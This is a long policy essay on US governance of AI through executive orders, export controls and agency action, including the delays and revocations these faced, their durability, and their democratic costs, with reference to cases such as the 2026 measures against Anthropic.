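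Evidence of compliance came fastest in the Anthropic case. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) had reported the shutdown in Fortune by 12:25 a.m., about seven hours later. For Biden's reporting duty, the public had to rely mostly on the government's word. In February 2024, Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) rated the duty "in progress" because the Commerce Department had not disclosed its dealings with the companies. In September, on day 317, BIS said in the Federal Register that some companies had completed the survey.

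Counting from signature understates how long a rule takes, because the agency drafts it beforehand. With an executive order, the president signs first and the agencies then start work. The revised chip controls of October 2023 bound most exporters in 31 days, but BIS had taken about a year to respond to Nvidia's redesigned chips. The EU's implementing act took effect 21 days after adoption, but at least eight months after the Commission began drafting it.

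### How agencies carried out earlier orders

Stanford researchers have checked several times whether agencies carried out AI orders. Their first study, Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), covered two orders from Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020. A later version, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), divided the three documents into 45 requirements and found public evidence of compliance for fewer than 40% of them.

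Agencies finished some of the work very late. The White House budget office issued guidance on regulating AI about 16 months after its deadline. Under the guidance, agencies with regulatory powers had to publish plans by May 2021, but by November 2022 only five of the 41 agencies that the researchers examined had done so. The Energy Department wrote "None" in every section of its plan.

Agencies were also supposed to publish lists of their own uses of AI. The researchers checked 49 agencies and sub-agencies that an earlier study had found using AI, and 23 had published no list. Some published lists had obvious gaps. Customs and Border Protection had a public website about its facial-recognition system for travellers, but its department's list omitted the system.

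The study could miss work that agencies had done but not published. It also gave every requirement equal weight, so a minor report counted as much as guidance for the whole government. Lawrence and colleagues found few comparable studies of orders on other subjects, so it is hard to say whether agencies are worse at carrying out AI orders. Several agencies posted their lists after the study's first version came out in December 2022, perhaps because of the attention it drew.

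Agencies did better with Biden's order. After 90 days, the White House said that agencies had completed all 21 tasks due by then. Stanford HAI confirmed 11 of them and found partial progress on eight more. After 180 days, the White House said agencies had completed all 69 tasks. Stanford HAI confirmed 49 of these (71%), found 11 in progress, and found no conclusive evidence for the other nine. It counted a task as complete only if there was evidence beyond the White House's fact sheets, such as an agency announcement or a published report.

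The 71% may understate the share of tasks that agencies finished on time, since they may have finished others without saying so. It is also hard to compare with the figure of under 40% for the earlier orders, because the 71% leaves out tasks that were not yet due. Agencies had finished 54 of all 150 tasks (36%) at that point, but they still had time to do many of the others.

Agencies could finish dozens of these tasks on time without imposing a duty on any AI company. In the first 90 days, for example, the State Department ran a pilot programme for visa renewals, the National Science Foundation launched a shared computing resource for researchers, and the government's personnel office made it easier to hire AI specialists.

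Orders about how the government buys AI go through even more steps before they reach companies. A 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, set rules for agencies' own use of AI and required them to publish compliance plans. According to Stanford RegLab, 19 of the 24 largest agencies posted their plans by the deadline. But a plan does not bind a supplier until the agency writes it into a contract.

In January 2025, Trump signed an order giving the White House budget office 60 days to revise this memorandum and another on buying AI. The office took 70 days. The new purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, generally applied to contracts that agencies put out for bids at least 180 days after it was issued, so most suppliers would not have been subject to its terms until about eight months after Trump signed the order.

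Officials have a mixed record of carrying out Trump's later orders on time. The December 2025 order against state AI laws set deadlines for four tasks, and officials met only the first, for creating a task force. A White House official said that the framework for voluntary model review, required by another order, was ready on time, but it is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check. A commentary in Tech Policy Press objected that this second order leaves the most important judgements to a classified process inside an intelligence agency. The Stanford researchers' method depends on public evidence, so it would be of little use for assessing that process.

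### Why the work takes so long

Lawrence and colleagues mainly blamed a shortage of experts, staff and committed leaders. They cited an estimate that about 60% of new machine learning PhDs went into industry in 2020 and less than 2% into government. They also cited a study of 22,000 regulations that found that vacant leadership posts, thin staffing and heavy workloads held back the rules presidents cared about most. According to FedScoop, the January 2025 Stanford study of Biden's policies also pointed to a lack of money, because agencies had not requested enough for their AI work.

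Agencies may also work less hard on an order they expect the next president to drop. Lawrence and colleagues could not rule this out, because Trump signed one of the two orders they studied in December 2020, after losing the election.

Missing definitions also caused delay. The earlier orders did not specify which agencies had to publish plans or lists, or whether a department should answer for the offices inside it. The researchers asked a member of the committee responsible for deciding which agencies had to publish plans, but got no answer. A missing definition can also delay a series of tasks. Under the order against state AI laws, the communications regulator was still waiting in April 2026 for the Commerce Department to decide which laws were "onerous".

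BIS had to do more legal work for its reporting rule than for its survey. The proposal counted as a "significant regulatory action", which normally requires review by the White House budget office before publication. BIS also had to certify that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses, and to define terms such as "training run" and "covered U.S. person".

A survey normally needs approval as well. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the government cannot punish anyone for ignoring a federal questionnaire that lacks a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget. But BIS already had a number for its industry surveys, which presumably helped it send its questions to AI developers so quickly.

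Public consultation explains little of the delay in this case. The comment period lasted 30 of the 448 days between the signing of Biden's order and its revocation. BIS took 229 days after sending the survey to publish a draft rule, and it had another 101 days between the close of comments and the revocation. Consulting added more than 30 days, because officials also need time to read and answer comments, but skipping the comment period would have saved much less time than publishing the draft in the spring of 2024.

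### What a delay means when models keep improving

One way to put these delays in perspective is to compare them with the growth in what models can do. METR (2026) measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In January 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If the trend is steady, the growth during a delay is:

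growth factor = 2^(days of delay ÷ 131)

For a delay of 90 days, roughly the time BIS took to send its survey, the factor is 2^0.69, or about 1.6. For the 317 days BIS took to propose a rule, the factor is 2^2.42, or about 5.4. So if the best model could do one-hour tasks on the day the president signed an order, the best model on day 317 could do tasks of more than five hours.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR gave a range of 107 to 161 days, which puts the factor for 317 days between 3.9 and 7.8. For models released since 2024, the doubling time is 89 days and the factor is about 12. For the full series since 2019, the doubling time is 196 days and the factor is about 3.

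None of these numbers measures risk. METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems, and completing longer ones does not show whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or whether its safeguards work. In a note that METR (2026) published a week before the new estimate, one of the method's main developers wrote that the tasks models could complete were 40 to 100 times shorter when the work required looking at a computer screen. He also warned that doubling the task length does not double how much work people can give to AI, because a model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take more work to fix. Some jobs are also not worth automating unless the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

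More recent evidence has not settled how fast models are improving at real work. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's trend exaggerates what models can do in practice. He cited internal OpenAI data in which the length of real tasks that models could do reliably grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolating the trend would predict.

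Delay harms some measures more than others. BIS's quarterly reporting rule would still have been useful a year late, because it would have covered whatever large models companies were training when it took effect. But a fixed limit on chip performance can go out of date while officials are still drafting it.

### Speed without a standard

The letter to Anthropic was fast partly because Lutnick could skip nearly everything that slowed BIS down in 2024. He named two models instead of defining a frontier model, and he did not have to work out which companies were covered or ask the public for comments. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the only evidence it had received by that evening was verbal.

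The drawback is that other developers learned very little about what the government expected of them. Lutnick published no reasons and did not say how serious a jailbreak had to be before he would act. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases of frontier models. The government did not apply it to everyone, but a company preparing a launch that summer could not tell from any published rule whether it would be next.

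A measure can be both fast and general, as the chip controls were. In October 2022, six weeks after its letter to Nvidia, BIS published technical limits and its reasons for them, and some provisions bound every exporter that day. By early December 2026, almost six months after the letter to Anthropic, BIS had published no rule on access to AI models.

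## What later administrations reversed and what survived

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), the order Trump used, cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. It lists the AI order as item 59, between orders on vaccination rules for federal workers and sanctions over the West Bank.

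Revoking an executive order cancels the president's instructions, but the actions agencies have already taken under it stand until someone reverses them. When Trump revoked Biden's AI order, he therefore told two White House advisers to review those actions. Some parts of Biden's AI policy ended that day, and others are still in use almost two years later.

| Part of the policy | Legal basis | What happened |
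|---|---|---|
| Reports from AI developers | Biden's order, using section 705 of the Defense Production Act | The instruction to collect reports ended, and the quarterly rule never became final |
| Rules for agencies' own use of AI (M-24-10) | A 2020 statute that requires such a memorandum | Officials replaced it with a similar one, M-25-21 |
| US AI Safety Institute | A decision by the Commerce Department | The department renamed it, and it still tests models |
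| NIST's risk framework | A separate 2020 statute | It stayed in place, though Trump's 2025 action plan asked for changes |

### Why some parts lasted

The reporting duty had little to protect it. Trump's order did not change BIS's statutory power to send surveys, but BIS had begun questioning AI developers only because Biden told it to, and no law required it to continue. The companies had no obvious reason to defend a duty to disclose their own plans.

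M-24-10 had a firmer legal basis. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires the White House budget office (OMB) to issue a memorandum on how agencies use AI, as a footnote in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) acknowledges. Trump's officials could therefore rewrite the memorandum but not drop it without issuing a replacement.

The new OMB memos kept much of the earlier policy on how agencies use AI. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found that they retained agencies' chief AI officers, oversight boards and public lists of AI uses. They merged two categories of sensitive uses into one, called "high-impact". Agencies must still test these systems before using them, assess their effects, monitor them and let people intervene. However, the deadline to comply moved from December 2024 to April 2026,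 and the list of example high-impact uses no longer includes election infrastructure.

The 2020 Act required a memorandum, but that does not explain why the new one was so similar to the previous one. One reason is probably that at least 57 agencies had already appointed chief AI officers by July 2024. AI companies also had little reason to fight the rules, which bound only agencies, and many of the ideas dated back to an order from Trump's first term.

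The AI Safety Institute survived without a statute. Biden's Commerce Department had set it up within NIST in 2023 to test advanced models. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop wrote that its main role "appears to be more or less the same", and NIST (2025) described it as the industry's main point of contact for testing. The institute was small and cheap, and developers wanted to work with it, so the administration had little to gain by closing it.

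Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a real change of priorities, from reducing long-term risk to promoting innovation and speed. Later events partly support him. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. CAISI kept its staff and most of its work, including testing models, but its results seem to have had little influence on the export controls against Anthropic.

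NIST's voluntary risk framework was the least exposed to reversal. NIST published it in January 2023, nine months before Biden's order, so revoking the order did not affect it. Trump's July 2025 action plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but not to withdraw the framework.

### How long executive orders usually last

Presidents leave most executive orders alone. Lowande and Poznansky examined roughly 6,500 orders issued from 1937 to early 2021 in *Executive Action that Lasts* and counted about 1,600 revocations, or about one for every four orders. That ratio makes orders look more durable than they are, because an order can remain on the books long after it has stopped mattering. In 1986, for example, President Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, which the White House called "obsolete or inactive".

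Lowande and Poznansky found that an order had, on average, an 11% chance of being revoked during the next presidential term. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 6.6 points lower if the order directly moved, disposed of or assigned government property or staff. Such orders have effects that a successor can't easily undo. In 2015 President Obama ordered the recall of some military equipment from local police forces, and the government destroyed much of it, including armoured vehicles that soldiers in Michigan blew up for target practice. Trump revoked the order two years later but could not bring back the destroyed equipment.

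The political scientist Sharece Thrower followed executive orders from 1937 to 2013 in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017) to see how an order's origins and the later political climate affected how long it lasted. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower explained that orders made during conflict between the president and Congress tend to last longer because they are better drafted and have broader support.

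A working paper on the same subject, *Between Two Fires*, covers 2,951 orders issued between 1955 and 2013. Presidents revoked 32.9% of them and substantially amended 11.2%. On average, an order had a 1.1% chance of being revoked each year. The odds of revocation were 86% lower when the president's opponents controlled Congress than when his own party did. For an order with the average risk, that would reduce the yearly chance from 1.1% to about 0.16%. The odds were also 83% lower when 46% of the public disapproved of the president than when 28% did.

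These estimates are somewhat uncertain. When Lowande and Poznansky corrected errors in Thrower's 2017 data and repeated the analysis, many of the effects grew, shrank or changed direction depending on which other factors they included. Disagreement between the issuing president and the current one was the most reliable predictor.

Biden's AI order fits the pattern fairly well. Trump belonged to the other party and disagreed with the order, and his party controlled both chambers of Congress. He was also in his first year, when presidents revoke the most orders, as Thrower wrote in The Fulcrum's *Trump's executive orders can make change*. The order consisted mostly of instructions, which are easy to cancel. Republicans controlled the House when Biden signed it, which fits the pattern less well, but Biden had not negotiated the order with them, so it lacked the broader support that Thrower thinks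 makes such orders last.

### Would a rule or a statute have lasted?

A final rule is harder to remove because an agency normally has to repeat notice and comment and give reasons. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency must explain a policy change more fully if it contradicts the agency's earlier factual findings or if people have come to rely on the old policy. In 2020 the Court blocked Trump's first attempt to end DACA, a programme that protects from deportation people who were brought to the country illegally as children, partly because officials had not properly considered people's reliance on it.

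Presidents don't have to meet this standard when they revoke an order, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover them. Most export controls are also exempt, which helps explain how BIS could abandon the Diffusion Rule with an announcement.

Congress can also cancel a recent rule quickly. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, it needs only the president's signature and a simple majority in each chamber, because senators cannot filibuster. The agency may not reissue the rule in substantially the same form unless a new law allows it. A president will usually veto the cancellation of his own administration's rule, so the Act matters most after the White House changes hands, when the new Congress gets another chance to cancel rules from the last months of the previous Congress. Congress cancelled only one rule under the Act before 2017, then 16 in Trump's first two years.

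For Biden's last rules, the Congressional Review Act's lookback period began in August 2024. BIS did not propose its quarterly reporting rule until September, so even if BIS had finished the rule before Biden left office, the new Republican Congress could have cancelled it within weeks. If BIS had finished it by July, Trump's officials would probably have had to repeal it through a new rulemaking, which is slower.

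Statutes are the most durable of these instruments, since repealing one usually takes 60 votes in the Senate. But a statute protects only what its text requires. The AI in Government Act required a memorandum for agencies but left most of the memorandum's contents to the budget office. Statutes can also expire, as most of the Defense Production Act briefly did.

### Flexibility or instability

Easy revocation is useful when regulating a technology that changes this fast. In 2023 nobody knew whether 10^26 operations was the right threshold for reporting, and a president could have dropped it in a day if it had proved useless. The EU wrote its threshold into a statute and still has not updated it. A new president can also discard a predecessor's mistakes with little effort.

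The drawback is that policy may follow elections rather than evidence. A company that expects a duty to disappear with the next president has good reason to do the minimum, or to wait. This did little harm in the case of the reporting duty, because the quarterly reports would have cost companies little, but it would do more if a duty required expensive security or a permanent team of testers. Conversely, Brookings argued that because the memoranda changed so little, agencies' spending on AI experts and oversight would stay worthwhile under later presidents.

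Allies have a similar problem. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have agreed to share research and model testing, but a commerce secretary could presumably end that agreement as easily as Lutnick changed CAISI's name. The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer, so it can manage without much American help. A smaller country that relied on CAISI's published assessments would have lost them in June 2026 without any say.

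The reasons officials gave for their reversals are a fair test of the two views. In his January 2025 order, Trump justified all 78 revocations together by attacking the "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" of Biden's administration. He mentioned diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, but gave no reason that concerned AI. When OMB replaced its memoranda, the White House (2025) quoted officials who blamed bureaucracy for agencies' slow adoption of AI. This claim does concern AI policy and may be true, but the officials offered no data for it.

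Lutnick said he was changing the AI Safety Institute because "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security, MeriTalk reported. He promised its standards would no longer limit innovators, although the standards were voluntary. The reversals on chip exports had more to do with trade and bargaining with companies than with anything new about the chips' capabilities.

Two decisions in 2026 fit the optimistic view better. Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5 after CAISI tested a new safeguard, though he also got promises of cooperation. In June, Trump invited developers to submit their models for testing before release, less than 17 months after he had cancelled Biden's testing and reporting policy. Models had become much better at hacking in the meantime, and he could respond without waiting for Congress.

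Trump's change of mind also shows what the government lost through the first reversal. If the reporting duty had continued, officials would have received developers' test results on software vulnerabilities throughout 2025 and could have seen the problem coming. On this record, executive power let the government respond to new evidence once the danger was hard to ignore, but the early reversals had much more to do with who was in office than with new evidence.

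### Keeping the speed and adding stability

One option is a sunset clause. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a House draft with a three-year limit on preemption. An expiry date makes legislators revisit a measure they wrote in a hurry, but it only stops the measure from lasting too long. If Biden had set his AI order to expire after three years, Trump could still have revoked it after 448 days, because a president cannot bind his successor.

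Congress could let agencies end reporting requirements but make it harder to do so abruptly. When it gives an agency power to demand reports from AI developers, it could also require the agency to give 60 days' notice before ending the requirement, describe what it has learned from the reports, and publish its reasons, including what has changed.

When Trump revoked Biden's AI order, emergency laws required him to report the revocation to Congress, because the order had amended an earlier one about a national emergency. He did so eight weeks later, on 17 March 2025, in a one-paragraph letter that gave no reason. For such reports to explain a revocation, Congress would need to specify what the explanation must contain.

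The most durable option is for a president to start a programme quickly and Congress to write it into law once it has proved useful. Several legislators want to write CAISI into law. Representative Jay Obernolte called it "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency", and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that Congress should make CAISI permanent, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

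Congress has been slow to make the institute permanent, even with support from both parties. A Senate committee approved a bill to do so in 2024, and senators had to introduce a new version in February 2026 (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*). The House science committee approved Obernolte's bill in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A broader House draft that month would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

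A law that only makes CAISI permanent would not have prevented most of what happened to it in 2026, because the administration never tried to close it. To protect its work as well as its existence, Congress could give the director a fixed term and require CAISI to publish its assessments, apart from details that would help an attacker.

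## What governing AI by executive action costs democracy

Even a lawful and sensible executive measure can leave voters and their representatives with less say over AI than a statute would. The loss can take five forms: less debate beforehand, secrecy, unequal treatment of companies, poorly justified decisions, and a Congress that leaves a subject alone because the executive has already acted. These don't always occur together. For example, a published chip rule can skip consultation and still treat every exporter alike.

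### Five separate costs

BIS issued all five of its major AI chip rules without first taking public comment, which is the clearest case of lost deliberation. Comments would not necessarily have improved the rules, and announcing a chip control in advance would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

The worst example of secrecy is the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models. Some of the secrecy comes from Congress, though, which wrote the confidentiality rule that keeps the public from seeing what AI developers told the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2024.

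The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 but left alone rival models that, by Anthropic's account, could find the same flaws. This unequal treatment does not prove favouritism, because officials had a warning about one model and believed they had to act within hours. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether officials favoured the rivals or acted in haste.

The Pentagon memo that counted Anthropic's dealings with the press as part of a security risk had the poorest reasoning. The Pentagon may still have had a better reason for the exclusion, since two of three appeals judges thought Claude's refusals justified it.

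Governments also improvised in the 2008 financial crisis. Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis* reports that Philip Wallach, who wrote a book about the crisis, called the result "adhocracy" because officials persistently failed to define clear principles for their actions. He thought this understandable in March 2008, when the Federal Reserve was scrambling to save the investment bank Bear Stearns. Haste is a weaker excuse once officials have had time to think. Lutnick could hardly have published criteria for restricting models on the evening of 12 June, but his department still had none in early December.

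The claim that executive action makes Congress stop legislating is the hardest to support. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology, and in November BIS issued a rule claiming much of that power over chips. The Senate now has less reason to hurry. But the bill had already gone ten months without becoming law when BIS issued the rule, so the rule did not cause that delay.

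### Can legislatures keep up?

Some scholars think legislatures will always lose ground to executives in a crisis. Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, compared the American responses to the September 11 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis. They borrowed the idea that legislatures "come too late" from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist of the 1920s and 1930s.

Posner and Vermeule argued in 2009 that nobody knows before a crisis who will gain or lose from an emergency law. That makes a fair law easier to write, but it also gives no group of legislators a strong reason to push for one. Once the crisis starts, two chambers and their committees can't respond quickly, so they mostly adjust what the executive proposes. Meanwhile, officials find creative readings of old statutes and improvise measures for particular firms. Their account describes the June 2026 letter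 to Anthropic very well.

They also doubted that laws passed in calmer times restrain presidents for long. Congress passed several after the Watergate scandal, including the National Emergencies Act, but public anger faded and later Congresses did not enforce them. In their 2010 book *The Executive Unbound*, they concluded that public opinion and elections restrain presidents more than statutes and courts do. Posner later complained in *The Executive Unbound, Trump ed* that readers had caricatured this view. He had never claimed that Congress and the courts impose no limits, but he still preferred action to gridlock.

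Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, replied with the example of September 2008, when Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson got down on one knee before House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and begged for Congress to act. Paulson had the expertise and a real emergency, but the Federal Reserve had reached the limits of its legal authority. Huq argued that law and politics work together to constrain the executive. For instance, Congress stopped President Obama from emptying the prison at Guantánamo Bay by forbidding him to spend money on transferring detainees.

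The AI cases partly support Huq. Judge Lin blocked most of the measures against Anthropic within a month, more than seven months before the next election. Political restraint also depends on voters knowing what the government has done, and they can't judge a framework they haven't seen. Posner and Vermeule's theory explains the events of one evening in June better than those of the preceding years. Biden signed his AI order in October 2023 without a sudden crisis, and Congress has had more than three years since then to pass a reporting law.

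The political theorist William Scheuerman also thinks that speed favours executives, but sees this as a threat to democracy. The designers of liberal democracies expected executives to act quickly and legislatures and courts to deliberate, according to Rhuthmos' *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time*, a summary of his 2004 book. So as economic and social life speeds up, power moves to the executive. In *Time and the Separation of Powers*, Scheuerman (2024) argues that this upsets the "clockwork" that is supposed to keep the branches in balance.

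One danger is that governments get used to running ordinary policy with emergency powers. In *The Economic State of Emergency*, Scheuerman (2000) pointed to Germany between 1930 and 1933, when governments that Schmitt advised used the constitution's emergency clauses for far-reaching economic and social regulation.

Legislatures are not all equally slow, which is the weak point in Scheuerman's argument. Britain passed its Coronavirus Act in less than a week, while the US Senate requires 60 votes for most bills. According to *Emergencies, Executive Power, and the Uncertain Future of US Presidential Democracy* (2018), American presidents are particularly tempted to exploit a crisis, real or not, because an independent president who faces an obstinate Congress can gain a lot by doing so. Some AI law also doesn't need to keep pace with new models. If Congress had given developers a right to a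 prompt hearing in 2023, that right would still have worked in 2026.

### Accountability through the president

Elena Kagan, later a Supreme Court justice, drew on her time in President Clinton's White House to defend presidential control of agencies on democratic grounds in *Presidential Administration* (2001). She argued that voters find the bureaucracy hard to follow but know who the president is, so they know whom to blame when he publicly tells an agency what to do. She also argued that he has to think about the whole country, while congressional committees often serve narrower interests and agency staff are unelected, and that he can push sluggish agencies to act.

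Kagan qualified this defence by arguing that presidential control is accountable only if it is open, and she criticised the Reagan White House for hiding its influence over agencies. She was also wary of presidents overriding experts on scientific and technical questions. Because Congress can rarely find the two-thirds majorities needed to overturn a presidential order, she relied on courts to stop presidents from exceeding their statutory powers.

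Trump's order against state AI laws meets her test of openness because he signed and published it, so anyone who dislikes it can blame him. The private request to OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 does not meet it, and judging how dangerous a jailbreak is seems to be the kind of technical question she had in mind. Her reliance on courts also looks optimistic here, because they have ruled on few of the AI measures.

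Kagan also considered whether Congress would give up once presidents took charge. The law professor Bruce Ackerman had suggested that legislators would be relieved to avoid hard decisions. Another scholar, Cynthia Farina, expected them to fight back with more oversight. Kagan thought Farina was probably right, since visible congressional oversight had grown at about the same time as presidential control. On AI, Ackerman and Farina may both be right, since members of Congress have often protested but have passed little legislation.

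Kagan's critics think she trusted presidents too much. Legal Planet's *Rethinking Presidential Administration* (2021) argued after Trump's first term that she had been right about the benefits and wrong about the risks. White House staff care about a president's agenda, and only the agency is committed to the statute it administers. The essay called for making White House review of agency decisions more public, but not for abolishing it.

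Kovacs (2021), in *From Presidential Administration to Bureaucratic Dictatorship*, objected that Kagan had assumed presidents want agencies to do their statutory jobs well. Some presidents try to weaken agencies by taking away their resources or damaging their reputation. The administration's treatment of CAISI, the government's model-testing centre, partly fits this description, because officials stopped it from publishing its assessments but let it keep testing.

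### Powers that need growing majorities

Ackerman proposed a way to let governments act at once without letting emergencies become permanent. He was writing after September 11 and had terrorism in mind. Under the scheme that Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, described, the executive would need more and more votes to continue:

- For the first week, or two if the legislature is not sitting, the executive can act alone.
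- A simple majority can extend the emergency for two or three months.
- The next two months need 60% of the votes, and the two after that need 70%.
- Every further two months needs 80%.

Opposition parties would hold most of the seats on the oversight committees and would see all the government's documents immediately. Ackerman expected a president to use his powers cautiously if he would soon need his opponents' votes. Ackerman did not think judges alone could restrain a president, because they are unreliable in a panic.

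If this timetable had applied to the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic from 3 March 2026, Hegseth would have needed a majority in each chamber by 10 March, 60% by 10 June, 70% by 10 August and 80% by 10 October. Democrats held more than 40% of the seats in both chambers, so he would probably have lost in June.

The scheme works less well for a danger that lasts. If someone stole a model that could help people make biological weapons, the threat would still exist after nine months, but 21 senators could end the government's emergency powers to deal with it. Congress could pass an ordinary law in the meantime, but officials use executive powers because passing laws is difficult.

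Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, attacked talk of leaving the Constitution behind in times of danger. Vermeule (2011), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, directly challenged Ackerman's ideas about emergency powers. Posner and Vermeule, in *Inside or Outside the System?*, complained that scholars who propose legal reforms often describe politicians as selfish and then ask the same politicians to adopt a public-spirited solution. Ackerman's scheme is also open to this criticism.

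The criticism is serious, because a majority party would have to give its opponents control of important committees. But politicians sometimes have selfish reasons to limit a power, especially when they expect the other party to hold it soon.

Chachko and Linos (2024) think the debate focuses too much on restraint. Most theories allow emergency powers only for restoring the pre-crisis situation. Chachko and Linos argue that governments can sometimes use them legitimately to change policy, if the crisis is severe and the government is open and accepts time limits. The usual theories fit AI badly because there is no stable earlier situation to restore while models keep improving. The June letter would still have failed Chachko and Linos's conditions on openness and time limits.

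### Why Congress struggles to end an emergency

Four obsolete emergency proclamations were still in effect in the 1970s, according to the history site Bunk. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto.

The Supreme Court made that method unusable in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country after his student visa expired, and the House overruled them under a law that let either chamber do so alone. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the president. A concurrent resolution passes both chambers but never goes to the president, so in 1985 Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

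A president who wants to keep an emergency in force now needs only 34 of the 100 senators, or just over a third of the House. In 2019 both chambers passed a resolution to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed it, and the House failed to override the veto. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, but only because Biden signed the resolution.

An emergency also lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents routinely renew most of them. Forty-three were in force in 2024, and Trump has declared several more since.

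Reformers want emergencies to end by default. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, which Senator Mike Lee introduced in 2019, an emergency would end after 30 days unless both chambers voted to continue it. This is compatible with *Chadha* because the emergency would expire under a law already in force, and Congress would not have to pass anything to stop it. Committees in both chambers approved similar bills in 2024, but none became law.

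Such a law would help less with AI than its supporters might hope. Lee's bill left out emergencies that rely only on IEEPA, the statute Biden used to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers. The Defense Production Act's reporting power, the export-control statute and the two purchasing laws used against Anthropic don't require a declared emergency.

### Positions in late 2026

On 14 September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. MeriTalk reported that he also said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the industry. The government does have a lot of power, which is why a president's own judgement is not enough of a safeguard. The electoral check on Trump is weaker because he cannot run for president again. Kagan thought second-term presidents would still care about their legacy and their party's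 next candidate, and Trump may too.

Several legislators have objected to particular uses of this power. In February, Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not passed the Defense Production Act to help Trump and Hegseth "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). She and Senator Andy Kim warned that using the Act this way would destroy support for it in both parties.

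After Trump's September posts, Senator Jacky Rosen asked Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, for an immediate hearing with AI executives. Cruz has said that AI needs "rules and guardrails" but that slowing it down is an "impossible endeavor". Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, told MeriTalk that the White House relied on "secret, arbitrary processes and vague threats of retaliation".

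Some developers also want clearer rules. Anthropic has asked Congress to set a process through which the government could block unsafe models, and OpenAI objected to making customer-by-customer approval permanent. Both companies have commercial reasons for these positions. A statute with notice and hearings would protect their launches, a national law might replace some state duties, and large developers can afford audits that would strain smaller competitors. But small companies also have an interest in fair procedure. Legion LegalTech lost overnight the model it was building its product on, and had even less chance to object than Anthropic.

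### Safeguards that cost little time

Most of the safeguards that an emergency order lacks can be added after it takes effect. The FRONTIER Act contains versions of several, and Congress could attach them to the export-control and purchasing statutes as well.

An agency could publish its reasons within a few days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Even a paragraph of explanation after the June letter would have given other developers some guidance.

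A short expiry date would not delay the first order either. If the controls on Fable 5 had lapsed after 14 days, Lutnick would have had to justify renewing them once before he lifted them on day 18. But officials would have to spend time on renewals during a real crisis, and might let a useful restriction lapse by mistake.

Companies also need a court hearing within days, with the order staying in force until the judge rules. Judge Lin issued her first injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, nearly as long as the export controls lasted. Judges would probably defer to officials on how dangerous a model is, but they can decide fairly quickly whether a statute covers the order and whether officials are punishing a critic.

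Finally, officials could send the evidence to the relevant congressional committees, in secret if necessary. Ackerman wanted the opposition to control those committees, which Congress is unlikely to allow. Giving both parties the same documents at the same time would achieve part of his aim, because the opposition would no longer depend on the majority to learn what had happened.

These safeguards apply to orders, so an official could avoid them by making a private request, as the White House did with GPT-5.6. Congress could let officials phone the company first but require them to write down any request to delay or limit a model's release and send a copy to the committees within three days.
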